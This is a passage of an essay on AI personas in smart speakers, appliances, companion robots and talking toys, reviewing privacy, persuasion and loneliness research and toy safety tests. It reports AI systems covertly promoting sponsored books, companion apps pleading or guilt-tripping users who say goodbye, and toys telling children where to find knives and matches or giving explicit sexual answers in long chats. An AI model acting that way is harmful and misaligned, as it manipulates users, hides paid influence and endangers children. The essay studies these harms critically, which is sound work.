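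In their survey, Seymour and Such described voice assistants to 1,314 users, varying how much the assistant relied on online services and what the explanation covered. They then asked how concerned people were and had them explain the assistant in their own words. Participants understood wake words well but had a poor grasp of "skill squatting", in which a malicious skill uses a name that sounds like a legitimate one.

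Explanations that included privacy information made people less concerned about privacy, while explanations that included information about trust made people more concerned about trustworthiness. Lower concern is good only if the device's privacy practices justify it, and reassuring text on the box doesn't remove recordings from a server. A maker who wants informed customers would do better to test whether they can say where a recording goes than whether they feel comfortable.

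A persona may affect how people feel about the path their data takes without affecting the path itself. Seymour and Such cite research linking humanlike voice assistants to more disclosure and to more favorable reactions to information sharing. Ryan reports that Edward Lank, one of the Waterloo researchers who had people draw avatars for Alexa and Siri, calls such assistants "data gathering tools that companies are using to sell us stuff". Lank's study collected people's impressions but didn't measure whether those impressions led them to reveal more.

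### How much of the harm comes from the persona

A sympathetic character might lead people to say more than a task requires, but people can also reveal too much to a device with no character if they don't know where the information goes. For example, someone who asks a nameless speaker for the nearest fertility clinic has told it only what the task requires, but might have typed the question into a private browser window if they had known that Amazon could keep the recording.

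Suppose, for illustration, that a household makes one personal remark a day to a speaker without a persona and 1.5 a day to a speaker with one, a larger effect than the experiments give any firm reason to expect. If the company keeps everything, after five years it will hold about 1,800 remarks from the first speaker and 2,700 from the second. If it deletes each remark after three months, it will never hold more than about 90 or 140. Compared with keeping all 2,700 remarks, removing the persona cuts the store by a third, while the deletion rule cuts it by about 95%.

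Counting remarks doesn't measure how damaging each one is. A single sentence about an affair could do more harm than a thousand about groceries, and deleting it comes too late if a reviewer has already heard it or another company has a copy. But the Federal Trade Commission's complaint was about how Amazon kept and deleted data, and Amazon could have treated recordings from a nameless speaker the same way. Leaks of recordings from talking toys also had more to do with poor security than with the toys' characters.

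The persona's most worrying effect may be that it makes questions seem natural. Penny can ask how the weekend went, but if a thermostat asked the same question, people would wonder why. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, people found the reciprocal chatbot's requests about as relevant and justified as the ordinary chatbot's, although it asked for far more. People who talked to the direct chatbot noticed it was asking too much, and some protected themselves by lying.

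A maker could address this by restricting what a device asks, whatever its persona. A refrigerator does not need to ask why its owner is cooking for one. If she mentions her divorce anyway, it can add one portion to the shopping list without storing the rest of what she said.

### People who never agreed

None of this would help the sister much. She didn't speak to the Echo, so its character didn't influence what she said, and she may not have known it was in the room. Seymour and Such note that people's understanding of these devices is especially incomplete in homes they share or visit. The woman who owns the speaker can review and delete her recordings, but her sister would have to know that the recording existed and ask her to delete it.

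Children talk to devices as well as near them, and a child who believes that Alexa is a friend may tell it things they would never tell a plain speaker. Removing the persona could therefore protect a child more than it protects a guest, though the device would still record every request the child made. Parents can ask for deletion, but according to the complaint in the Federal Trade Commission's case, Amazon kept some of the transcripts after parents did so.

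Guests would gain more from a speaker that processed speech on the device, sent only the request and discarded background voices. Amazon has moved away from on-device processing since March 2025. Owners can still turn off an Echo's microphones before guests arrive, but then they can't dictate a shopping list to it.

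## Can a persona be used to steer its user?

A refrigerator could detect that its owner cooks for one and suggest smaller packs of chicken to save her money. It could also mention how quiet the house must be, then offer her a subscription. Critics fear this second kind of influence and think a persona makes it easier. They are partly right, because a character can make appeals that a plain device can't, and some of these appeals affect people. But the largest experiments suggest that a company's instructions to its device, and the claims the device makes, matter more than its charm.

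### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a feeling or weakness rather than by giving someone reasons. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call persuasion rational when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative when it exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making, so giving someone false reasons can also be manipulation.

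Emotion alone doesn't make persuasion manipulative. A warning about old chicken may frighten someone, but the fear fits the danger. The same adviser can also use both legitimate persuasion and manipulation, like the fitness coach described by El-Sayed and colleagues, who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames a client about their body.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Many accounts treat secrecy as an important part of it, while others offer counterexamples. The definition above doesn't require secrecy. That seems right for household devices, since someone may notice that Penny is making them feel guilty and still give in.

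Advertising is less worrying when people recognize it. Over the years, people learn how sellers operate and allow for it, which marketing researchers call persuasion knowledge. Someone who sees "Sponsored" next to a water filter knows that a company paid to put it there and has a chance to resist, though an obvious advertisement can still play on people's fears.

### Three ways to sell a water filter

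Suppose a refrigerator's water filter is six months old, the maker recommends a new one at that age, and a replacement costs $50.

The refrigerator could show a notice on its screen, marked as an advertisement, with the filter's age and the price. The owner can read it whenever she likes or ignore it.

A neutral voice could give her the same facts while she is getting the milk and ask whether to order a filter, a question she would then have to answer or ignore. Nothing would mark the offer as an advertisement unless the voice said so, and she couldn't see what other filters cost.

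Penny might say that she worries about the children drinking that water, that the owner does so much for everyone, and that she would love to take care of this one thing. The worry is invented, and it hints at a danger without stating one. It also makes refusing feel slightly unkind. Penny mentions neither the filter's age nor its price.

The differences aren't always this clear. Penny could mix reasons with pressure by giving the age and the price and then saying she was worried. Even without a persona, the neutral voice could manipulate the owner by falsely telling her that the water was unsafe.

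Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes a real product somewhere between the neutral offer and the plea. Someone hungry on a Friday night sees a Papa Johns advertisement on an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, and starts an order. Alexa remembers their favorite toppings from past conversations and asks if they want a large pepperoni for "a relaxing night in". The advertisement is visible and the person wants dinner, so this may simply be convenient, but the assistant selling the pizza also sets their timers and turns off their lights.

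### An assistant named Charlie

Voorveld and Araujo (2020), in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, tested the effects of a voice and a human name separately. They asked 180 people to imagine having eight friends over for dinner and asking a virtual assistant which chocolate to buy for dessert. The assistant recommended a brand that didn't exist. Some people heard the recommendation from a smart speaker, some heard it from a phone, and others read it on a phone. In each group, the assistant was called "Charlie" for some people and had no name for the rest.

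Naming an assistant Charlie apparently made people a little easier to influence and less concerned about being influenced. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to follow the advice averaged 4.56 with Charlie and 4.15 with the nameless assistant. They also liked the brand more when Charlie recommended it. Yet they worried less about Charlie influencing their decisions and freedom of choice (3.48, compared with 4.02 for the nameless assistant).

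People were more willing to follow advice they read on the phone (4.63) than advice they heard from the smart speaker (3.97), which wasn't what the researchers had predicted. Those who heard the speaker were also the most worried about security. Smart speakers were newer in 2020, so people may be less wary of them now.

Participants with Charlie were slightly more aware that the recommendation was paid, though this difference could be due to chance. Voorveld and Araujo conclude that recognizing the advertising didn't protect people from its influence. That may be too strong, because people who recognized it were slightly less inclined to follow the recommendation, with a correlation of -0.16.

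Nobody in this experiment bought any chocolate. The name increased willingness to follow the advice by about 0.3 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and willingness was one of several outcomes the researchers tested. In the much larger investment experiment, the name "David" did not increase trust. These results give some reason to suspect that a human name helps a device sell things, but they don't establish it.

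### The persona or the arguments?

In a newer experiment, described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. The participants believed the choice was real. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, which is about what random choice would produce. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, a difference that could be due to chance. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored books. Most of the increase therefore came from the instruction to persuade rather than the change from search to conversation.

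The chatbot praised sponsored books extravagantly and tailored its pitch to the reader. But the tactics that best predicted success were adding warnings and caveats about rival books and keeping the descriptions of those books short and flat, neither of which needs a warm persona. The chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, so these correlations are weaker evidence than a test of each tactic would be.

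The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot had no honest basis for preferring them, and its slanted descriptions come close to manipulation under any definition. People didn't seem to dislike the results, though. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had used the persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers explained which books had been sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points.

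Even when the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% chose one, a fall too small to distinguish from chance. People can learn from a label beside a product that somebody paid for its placement, but not which sentences in the conversation the payment influenced.

Research on opinions also suggests that AI persuades people mainly through its arguments. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied conversations in which AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. A version told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8 points, even though it told more stories and appealed more to empathy. A single tailored message, with no chance to build rapport, had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

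Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found much the same with 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring its arguments to the person added less than one point. An approach modelled on deep canvassing, which relies on sustained, respectful conversation, did worse than telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise attributes much of AI's advantage over human experts to the number of checkable claims it makes.

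A nameless device that lists ten facts about water filters in a flat voice may influence people more than Penny does. Some of those facts may be wrong, since the methods that made the AI more persuasive in the 2025 political experiments also made it less accurate.

Some evidence suggests that rapport helps a persona steer its user. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one AI agent tried to change people's attitudes to their eating habits while they watched a second agent respond. When the second agent was persuaded, people changed their attitudes more if an icebreaker chat had come first. When it resisted, they changed less than people who saw no second agent.

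Getting people to act may also work differently from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, conversations of a few minutes raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The instruction to give information, which had been among the best at changing opinions, raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of tactics, including emotional appeals and anticipated regret, raised it by 23.7 points.

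Buying a filter is more like signing a petition than changing a political opinion. The petition appeals mainly worked on people who already supported the cause, just as an offer of pizza works best on someone who already wants one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that choosing the right tactic may matter less than getting people to talk to the AI at all. They paid their participants to talk to it, but a household device has to get people talking some other way. A persona could help, since people in the ten-country experiment sent more messages to the humanlike chatbot.

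None of these studies compared a familiar character with a plain voice while both tried to sell the same thing. They show that a company can influence people a great deal by telling a chatbot to persuade them, but not how much Penny would add to that influence.

### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

The clearest evidence about emotional appeals comes from companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or support from an AI character. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, noticed that people often say goodbye to these characters as they would to a person. Across three collections of real chatbot conversations, the share that included a goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%.

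The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times for each app. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but no human users took part. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others pleaded or ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

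In an experiment testing whether such replies work, 1,161 adults chatted with a character named Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange containing one of these replies, with the neutral one slightly changed, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

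| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

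All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages, in which people told Jessie off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, which suggests that some were following rules of courtesy that are unnecessary with a machine.

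The "one more thing" reply was the most effective and did the company no apparent harm. People who read it were no more inclined to quit than those who read the neutral reply, whereas the needy and forceful replies put many people off.

Much of this doesn't carry over to a refrigerator. De Freitas and colleagues contrast companion apps with Siri and Alexa, which they describe as neutral and transactional. People shut a refrigerator door without saying goodbye, and its maker earns nothing from keeping them in the kitchen. The closest equivalents to a goodbye come when someone turns down an offer, cancels a subscription or decides to replace the machine, and Penny could then say that she would miss the family.

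A plea like that might work better or worse than Jessie's, because Jessie's users had known her for only 15 minutes. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but the experiment didn't test pleas, and both periods are far shorter than five years in the same kitchen. Appliance makers also have less reason to worry about annoying customers. Someone who finds an app clingy can easily delete it, but few people will throw out a working refrigerator because its persona annoys them.

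The "one more thing" reply would transfer most easily to appliances, because the device doesn't have to claim feelings. A nameless refrigerator could say, "Before you close the door, there's something about your milk." MediaPost's *Amazon Brings Voice Assistant To The Web, Expanding Ad Reach* lists "By The Way Voice Suggestions" among the advertising formats on Alexa+. Such a suggestion may be useful if, say, the milk is about to expire, so whether it manipulates anyone depends on what the device says next.

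### How makers earn money after the sale

Samsung has tried advertising on refrigerators that people already own. Its head of research and development had said that it had no plans for advertisements on its home screens. But in May 2025 an executive at its advertising business told advertisers that he envisioned their messages on "every screen in the connected home", according to SamMobile (2025). That September, Samsung confirmed to Fortune (2025) that it was starting an advertising pilot on Family Hub refrigerators in the United States.

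Android Authority (2025) reported that the advertisements appeared while the display was idle. They didn't appear when the screen showed art or photographs, and owners could opt out, according to ChannelNews' *Samsung Shows Ads on $2,700 Smart Fridges But Will Allow Opt-Out*. This makes them similar to the screen notice for the water filter, which annoys some owners but is easy to recognize and ignore. The update that added a new advertising space to the screen also enabled Bixby to recognize voices, Android Authority reported. A maker with both features could have the assistant suggest ice cream to whichever child was asking for a snack.

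Amazon has brought advertising much closer to the conversation. It announced Alexa+ in February 2025 at $20 a month (Goldman, 2025, *Amazon’s new AI-powered Alexa is finally here*) and included it with Prime membership. That summer, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that advertising in longer conversations could help people discover products and serve "as a lever to drive revenue" (quoted in Thurrott, 2025, *Amazon May Introduce Ads in Conversations With Alexa+*).

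Alexa+ on the Echo Show then began to answer requests for product recommendations with what Amazon Ads calls "a mix of organic and sponsored options". By June 2026, Amazon was automatically enrolling existing sponsored-ad campaigns in Alexa+ conversations. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) calls a customer's request to Alexa for the best lamp for a child's room "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment". The pizza and concert advertisements, which let people buy without leaving the conversation, followed later in June. PPC Land (2026) reports that Amazon tends to launch Alexa+ features without advertising and add it afterwards, and that the advertising has spread to other makers' hardware, such as Bose speakers.

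Amazon meant Alexa+'s personality to be "smart, considerate, empathetic, and inclusive", according to *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*. Advertisers benefit from any goodwill this personality has earned. But someone who asks for a lamp does want to hear about lamps, and voice shopping can help customers. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that shoppers can set price alerts and see a year of price history, which helps them judge whether a discount is real.

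A company that charges a subscription has less need for advertising, and Jassy has raised the possibility of versions of Alexa+ without advertisements, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy to Bring AI-Driven Ads into Alexa+ Conversational Shopping*. But a subscription also gives the company a reason to make the character hard to give up. De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps. The five that used manipulative farewells all sold premium extras, while Flourish, which used no such farewells, sold none. Six apps are too few to show that money explains the difference, and Flourish also had a different purpose from the others.

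### Is a persona necessary, or sufficient?

Defenders of personas can reply that a persona is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, so critics should object to the manipulation rather than the persona.

The first half of the reply is correct. Some websites label the button for declining an offer "No, I like paying full price", which shames people even though the button has no name or voice. The e-book experiment supports the point less directly. Salvi and colleagues got a large effect from an instruction, without giving the chatbot a special character, but the chatbot used emotional language and sounded less neutral than a plain refrigerator would.

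A chatbot can have a persona without manipulating its users. Flourish, which presents itself as a "Wellness Buddy", never tried to stop its users from leaving. El-Sayed and colleagues list humanlike features among the things that make AI more persuasive, but they also point out that a chatbot with a human appearance can give people factual arguments for, say, greener transport.

However, a persona could raise the risk of manipulation without being necessary or sufficient for it, just as alcohol raises the risk of a car crash. The evidence that it does is modest. A human name had a small effect on an imaginary purchase, and pleas kept people in a chat for about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. Unlike false claims, pleas depend on a character, because a thermostat with no claimed feelings can't say that it will be lonely.

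If a maker dropped the Penny persona but still instructed the device to promote the maker's own filters, most of the problem would probably remain. Pleading would serve much less purpose if Penny had nothing to sell. This favors rules about selling over rules about character. The European Union's AI Act already bans some manipulative techniques, regardless of how the device sounds.

One practical advantage of rules about character is that outsiders can check them. Anyone in the kitchen can hear a refrigerator say it is worried, but only the maker can read its instructions, and the maker can change them overnight. In one version of the e-book experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to hide that it was promoting certain books. Even so, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% noticed any bias.

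## Companion robots and talking toys

The claim that a device can do its job without a persona is weakest for companion robots and talking toys, because their job is to provide company. A refrigerator without a persona still keeps food cold, but a companion robot without one is little more than a moving speaker. The possible harm is also greater, since the people who get these devices are often lonely, bereaved or very young, and the makers want them to become attached.

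The question should be considered separately for adults and children. An 80-year-old widow can understand what a companion robot is, decide that she likes it anyway, and give it away if she stops liking it. A four-year-old didn't choose her talking bear and may believe that it loves her.

### New York's ElliQ program

ElliQ is a tabletop device from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It has a tablet and a lamp-like head that turns and lights up, and it starts conversations without waiting for a command. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving it to older residents in 2022. In August 2023 the agency and the company announced "a 95% reduction in loneliness" in a press release that OurCrowd (2023) reposted. Newsday repeated the figure and described the technology as successful so far.

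It is hard to tell what fell by 95%. On its website, Intuition Robotics (2024) asks what the figure means "exactly" but answers with usage statistics: people engaged with ElliQ more than 30 times a day, and 75% of the interactions had to do with well-being. The figure can hardly be an average drop in loneliness scores. On one common three-question scale, for example, scores run from 3 to 9, so even a drop from the highest score to the lowest would be only 67%. More likely, 95% of the users who answered said they felt less lonely. That would be a much weaker result, because a slight improvement would count as much as a large one.

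The pilot had no comparison group. The agency was looking for isolated people, and people who join a program when they are loneliest tend to feel somewhat better a year later regardless. The program also began as older people were starting to go out again after the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, which had increased loneliness, according to the press release.

How many people the figure covers is also not entirely clear. The press release describes a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers, but almost two months later Fortune (2023) reported that just over 300 of a planned 834 had received a device.

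One of them was Elicati, whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She wondered whether she "could have made it" through the months that followed without ElliQ, and said it gave her somebody to talk to. When she fell in her TV room, the device heard her call out and phoned her neighbor and then her daughter. A nameless speaker could have made those calls, but it probably wouldn't have felt like somebody to talk to. The reasons for not giving a refrigerator a persona aren't enough to justify taking that away from her. Still, her story can't show how often ElliQ helps, and journalists rarely meet the people who stopped using theirs.

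### Robot animals in care homes

Better evidence comes from care homes, mostly from studies of robots that look like animals. In a 2008 study by Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 38 residents of long-term care homes had eight weeks of visits from a living dog, visits from Sony's robot dog AIBO, or no visits. Loneliness fell in both groups that had visits, compared with the group that had none. Residents became attached to AIBO, but those who were more attached didn't improve more, so attachment doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Part of the benefit may have come from having something to look forward to each week.

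A 2013 trial by Robinson and colleagues in New Zealand used Paro, a furry robot seal that moves and makes seal noises when people stroke it. The researchers randomly assigned 40 care home residents to sessions with Paro or to the home's usual activities for 12 weeks. Residents who spent time with Paro became less lonely than the others. They also talked to and touched Paro more than they did the home's dog.

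Both trials were small, and neither shows whether the robot's behavior mattered or whether any soft object with a face would have worked as well. Moyle and colleagues tested this question in 2017 with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. For ten weeks, some residents had sessions with Paro, others with the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Paro improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, at least on some measures. Its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that it held residents' attention better, as they looked at it and talked to it more. The trial didn't measure loneliness, and people with dementia may respond differently from someone like Elicati. But it is one of the few experiments that removed a companion's behavior and kept everything else the same, and residents still got most of the benefit.

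Paro also has much less of a persona than ElliQ. It has a name and seems pleased when somebody strokes it, but it can't give advice, ask about a user's family or recommend a subscription. The care home trials therefore support giving lonely people a robot with an animal-like character, but provide little evidence about robots that talk.

### Controlled studies of AI companions

For conversation, the best evidence comes from chatbots on a screen. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the companion kept reducing loneliness over a week of use. The benefit depended especially on whether people felt heard. This supports the designers, since a flat voice that only answers questions is unlikely to make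 anyone feel that way.

But feeling better after a chat is different from becoming less lonely. In a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, first-year university students spent two weeks messaging a random fellow student they didn't know, messaging a highly supportive chatbot, or keeping a short journal. The students with a human partner became less lonely, while those with the chatbot did no better than those who kept a journal.

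In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a 2025 experiment by Fang and colleagues, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, either by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more expressive, engaging voice. The voices at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. People who used the chatbot more each day also ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether using one helped or harmed people overall.

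Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing a persona like Penny's. In trials with 3,532 people, reported in December 2025, they varied how much relationship-seeking behavior a language model showed. A moderate amount made the model most appealing and produced the most attachment. But a month of use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological and social health. If that result holds for household devices, a maker could see owners grow more attached to its robot over several weeks and wrongly conclude that the robot was good for them.

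| Study | Participants | Comparison | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliQ pilot | Between 300 and 800 older New Yorkers | None | About a year | "95% reduction" in loneliness, measure unclear |
| Banks and colleagues | 38 care home residents | Living dog, or no visits | 8 weeks | Less lonely with either dog |
| Robinson and colleagues | 40 care home residents | Usual activities | 12 weeks | Less lonely with Paro |
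| Moyle and colleagues | 415 people with dementia | Switched-off Paro, or usual care | 10 weeks | Loneliness not measured; Paro beat the switched-off seal only on engagement |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults using AI companions | A person, videos and other activities | One session; a week in a further study | Less lonely, about as much as with a person |
| Li and colleagues | First-year students | A fellow student, or a journal | 2 weeks | No better than the journal |
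| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Text and two voices, but no group without a chatbot | 4 weeks | Heavier users were lonelier |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,532 adults | Models that sought a relationship more or less strongly | Up to a month | Attachment, but no discernible benefit |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A first-year student lives among hundreds of people who also want friends, and so has a better alternative to a chatbot. Someone who can no longer leave the house may be choosing between a robot and the television. The case for ElliQ depends on how it compares with what housebound people would otherwise have, which would be fairly easy to test. New York could have given half of its applicants a device straight away and the other half a weekly phone call, then switched the two groups after six months.

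### When the company closes

A companion robot can be lost when its maker's servers shut down, even if the robot itself still works. Jibo, a tabletop robot that danced, told jokes and recognized faces, went on sale in 2017 for $899. The company ran out of money and sold its assets in 2018. In March 2019 the robot told owners that its servers would soon be turned off, then danced after saying it had "really enjoyed our time together."

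Moxie was a robot that helped children aged five to ten practice social skills. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because a planned investment had fallen through. It said the $799 robots would stop working because they relied on its cloud service, and it couldn't promise refunds. Parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye, and the company supplied a letter to help adults explain what was happening. Former staff and Embodied then released software that lets owners with technical skills run the robot from their own computer.

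Makers of plain devices such as thermostats also switch off servers, and their customers lose money and get angry. A persona adds grief, because Moxie's young owners lost a companion they had confided in. Jibo's farewell speech was considerate in one way, since owners would probably have hated for it to stop mid-sentence. But it also treated a failed business as the end of a friendship, which directed people's feelings towards the robot instead of the company that sold it.

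The original AIBO robot dogs lasted better because they didn't depend on a server. Sony stopped repairing them in 2014, but owners kept them going for years with parts from broken ones. A maker could give its customers similar protection by letting a basic version of the character run on the device, or by committing in advance to release the software if the company closes. New York has a particular reason to ask for this in its ElliQ program, because some recipients had only recently lost a husband or wife.

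### Testing the toys

In a December 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, which rates media for children, 49% of 1,004 parents of children up to age eight had bought a talking toy or were considering buying one, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published a toy safety report every year for four decades, bought four of them in 2025. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describe the results. The toys were:

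- **Grok**, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio for ages 3 to 12 (no relation to the chatbot of the same name)
- **Kumma**, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, with no stated age range
- **Miko 3**, a $199 robot on wheels for ages 5 to 10, with a face on its screen
- **Robot MINI**, a $97 plastic robot that couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough for anyone to test it

The researchers set the user's age to five on the two toys that allowed it. They asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and asked about sex, drugs, violence and religion. Grok refused most of the questions about dangerous objects, though it suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3 told them where to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave likely places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes also advised asking an adult.

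Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model. When the researchers switched the bear to a model from the French company Mistral and asked how to light a match, it called them "little buddy" and explained the steps. It compared striking the match to strumming a tiny guitar and blowing it out to blowing out a birthday candle, and it also said that matches were for grown-ups. The bear's playful manner probably made the information more appealing to a small child, though it would have been just as dangerous in a flat voice.

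All three working toys usually avoided discussing sex and drugs early in a conversation. Their behavior differed in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour. Grok still refused to discuss real weapons. Miko 3 carried over little or nothing from one question to the next. When a researcher used a sexual term, Kumma, running on GPT-4o, explained it in detail and asked what the user would most like to try. In longer conversations it described explicit scenarios that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

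OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A toy that remembers a child and keeps her talking is therefore more likely to reach the point where the safeguards fail. Miko 3's poor memory made it less engaging but, in this respect, safer. Grok, however, sustained longer conversations and stayed within its limits, so makers don't have to choose between engagement and safety.

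Murray and colleagues accept that children are unlikely to ask such questions the way their researchers did. The toys also gave different answers at different times, so the tests show what can happen but not how often. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media's own assessment found more than a quarter of the toys' responses unsuitable for children. That figure gives a rough idea of frequency, but it depends heavily on what the testers asked.

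### What the makers changed

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models in the week after PIRG published its findings, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and its other AI toys and announced a safety audit of all its products. Futurism's *Bear Market* reports that the toys were soon back on sale, and Combs (2025) reports that the company changed Kumma after the audit.

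The changes seem to have worked. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The toy was still a teddy bear with a name and a friendly manner, so FoloToy had dealt with the worst of its behavior without removing the persona.

Other makers did less well. The GoLabs AI Panda gave the researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed by its maker for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed" review after the first. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). In December,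 Amazon began removing many more toys and introduced new safety checks, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026).

Some alarming replies seem to come simply from misheard questions. In a BBC investigation, somebody asked an AI teddy bear how babies are made and it answered, "I can't help with killing you." TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* explains that the bear had apparently misheard the question. If so, its safeguards may have worked as intended on the misheard question. A toy with no persona would mishear small children just as often, though that sentence might upset a child less coming from a plain speaker than from her bear.

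### How young children play with them

Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children at London children's centers playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, with nobody trying to make the toy fail. They then interviewed each child and a parent while the child drew. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes children who hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it, and one who suggested playing hide-and-seek.

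Gabbo often responded badly. When a five-year-old told it, "I love you," it reminded the child to keep to "the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said, "I'm sad," it misheard, said it was "a happy little bot" and asked what to talk about next. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, Gabbo said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

Gabbo dropped its character when it answered "I love you", and a designer might conclude that the toy needed a better persona. A critic might object that a toy shouldn't invite love from a five-year-old at all, however well it answers. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, shares the second concern. She points out that the toys often affirm their friendship with children who are only starting to learn what friendship means, and who may tell the toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult. A more convincing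 persona could make these problems worse.

The imaginary present is a different kind of failure because Gabbo has its own lines and can contradict the child. An ordinary teddy bear can open any present, because the child decides what it says. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". Children have always given their toys personas, but now a company supplies the persona and can change it.

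The researchers kept the study small so that they could observe closely. It had no comparison group of children with an ordinary soft toy. The children were meeting Gabbo for the first time, so the study can't show what a year with the toy would do. Goodacre notes that the hugs and kisses may simply reflect vivid imaginations. Many of the parents and educators hoped that such toys would help children's language, and some parents were keen to buy one.

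Older children can also take a robot's feelings seriously. In an experiment that Kahn and colleagues published in 2012, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie, which hidden adults controlled. A researcher then interrupted the robot's turn in a guessing game and put it in a closet while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. Most of the children believed that Robovie had feelings, and more than half said it wasn't all right to put it in the closet. Every child saw Robovie protest, so the experiment can't show how much the protests influenced their views. But the children's reactions suggest that Boden and colleagues had good reason to worry about makers claiming that a toy has needs.

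### The Bondu transcripts

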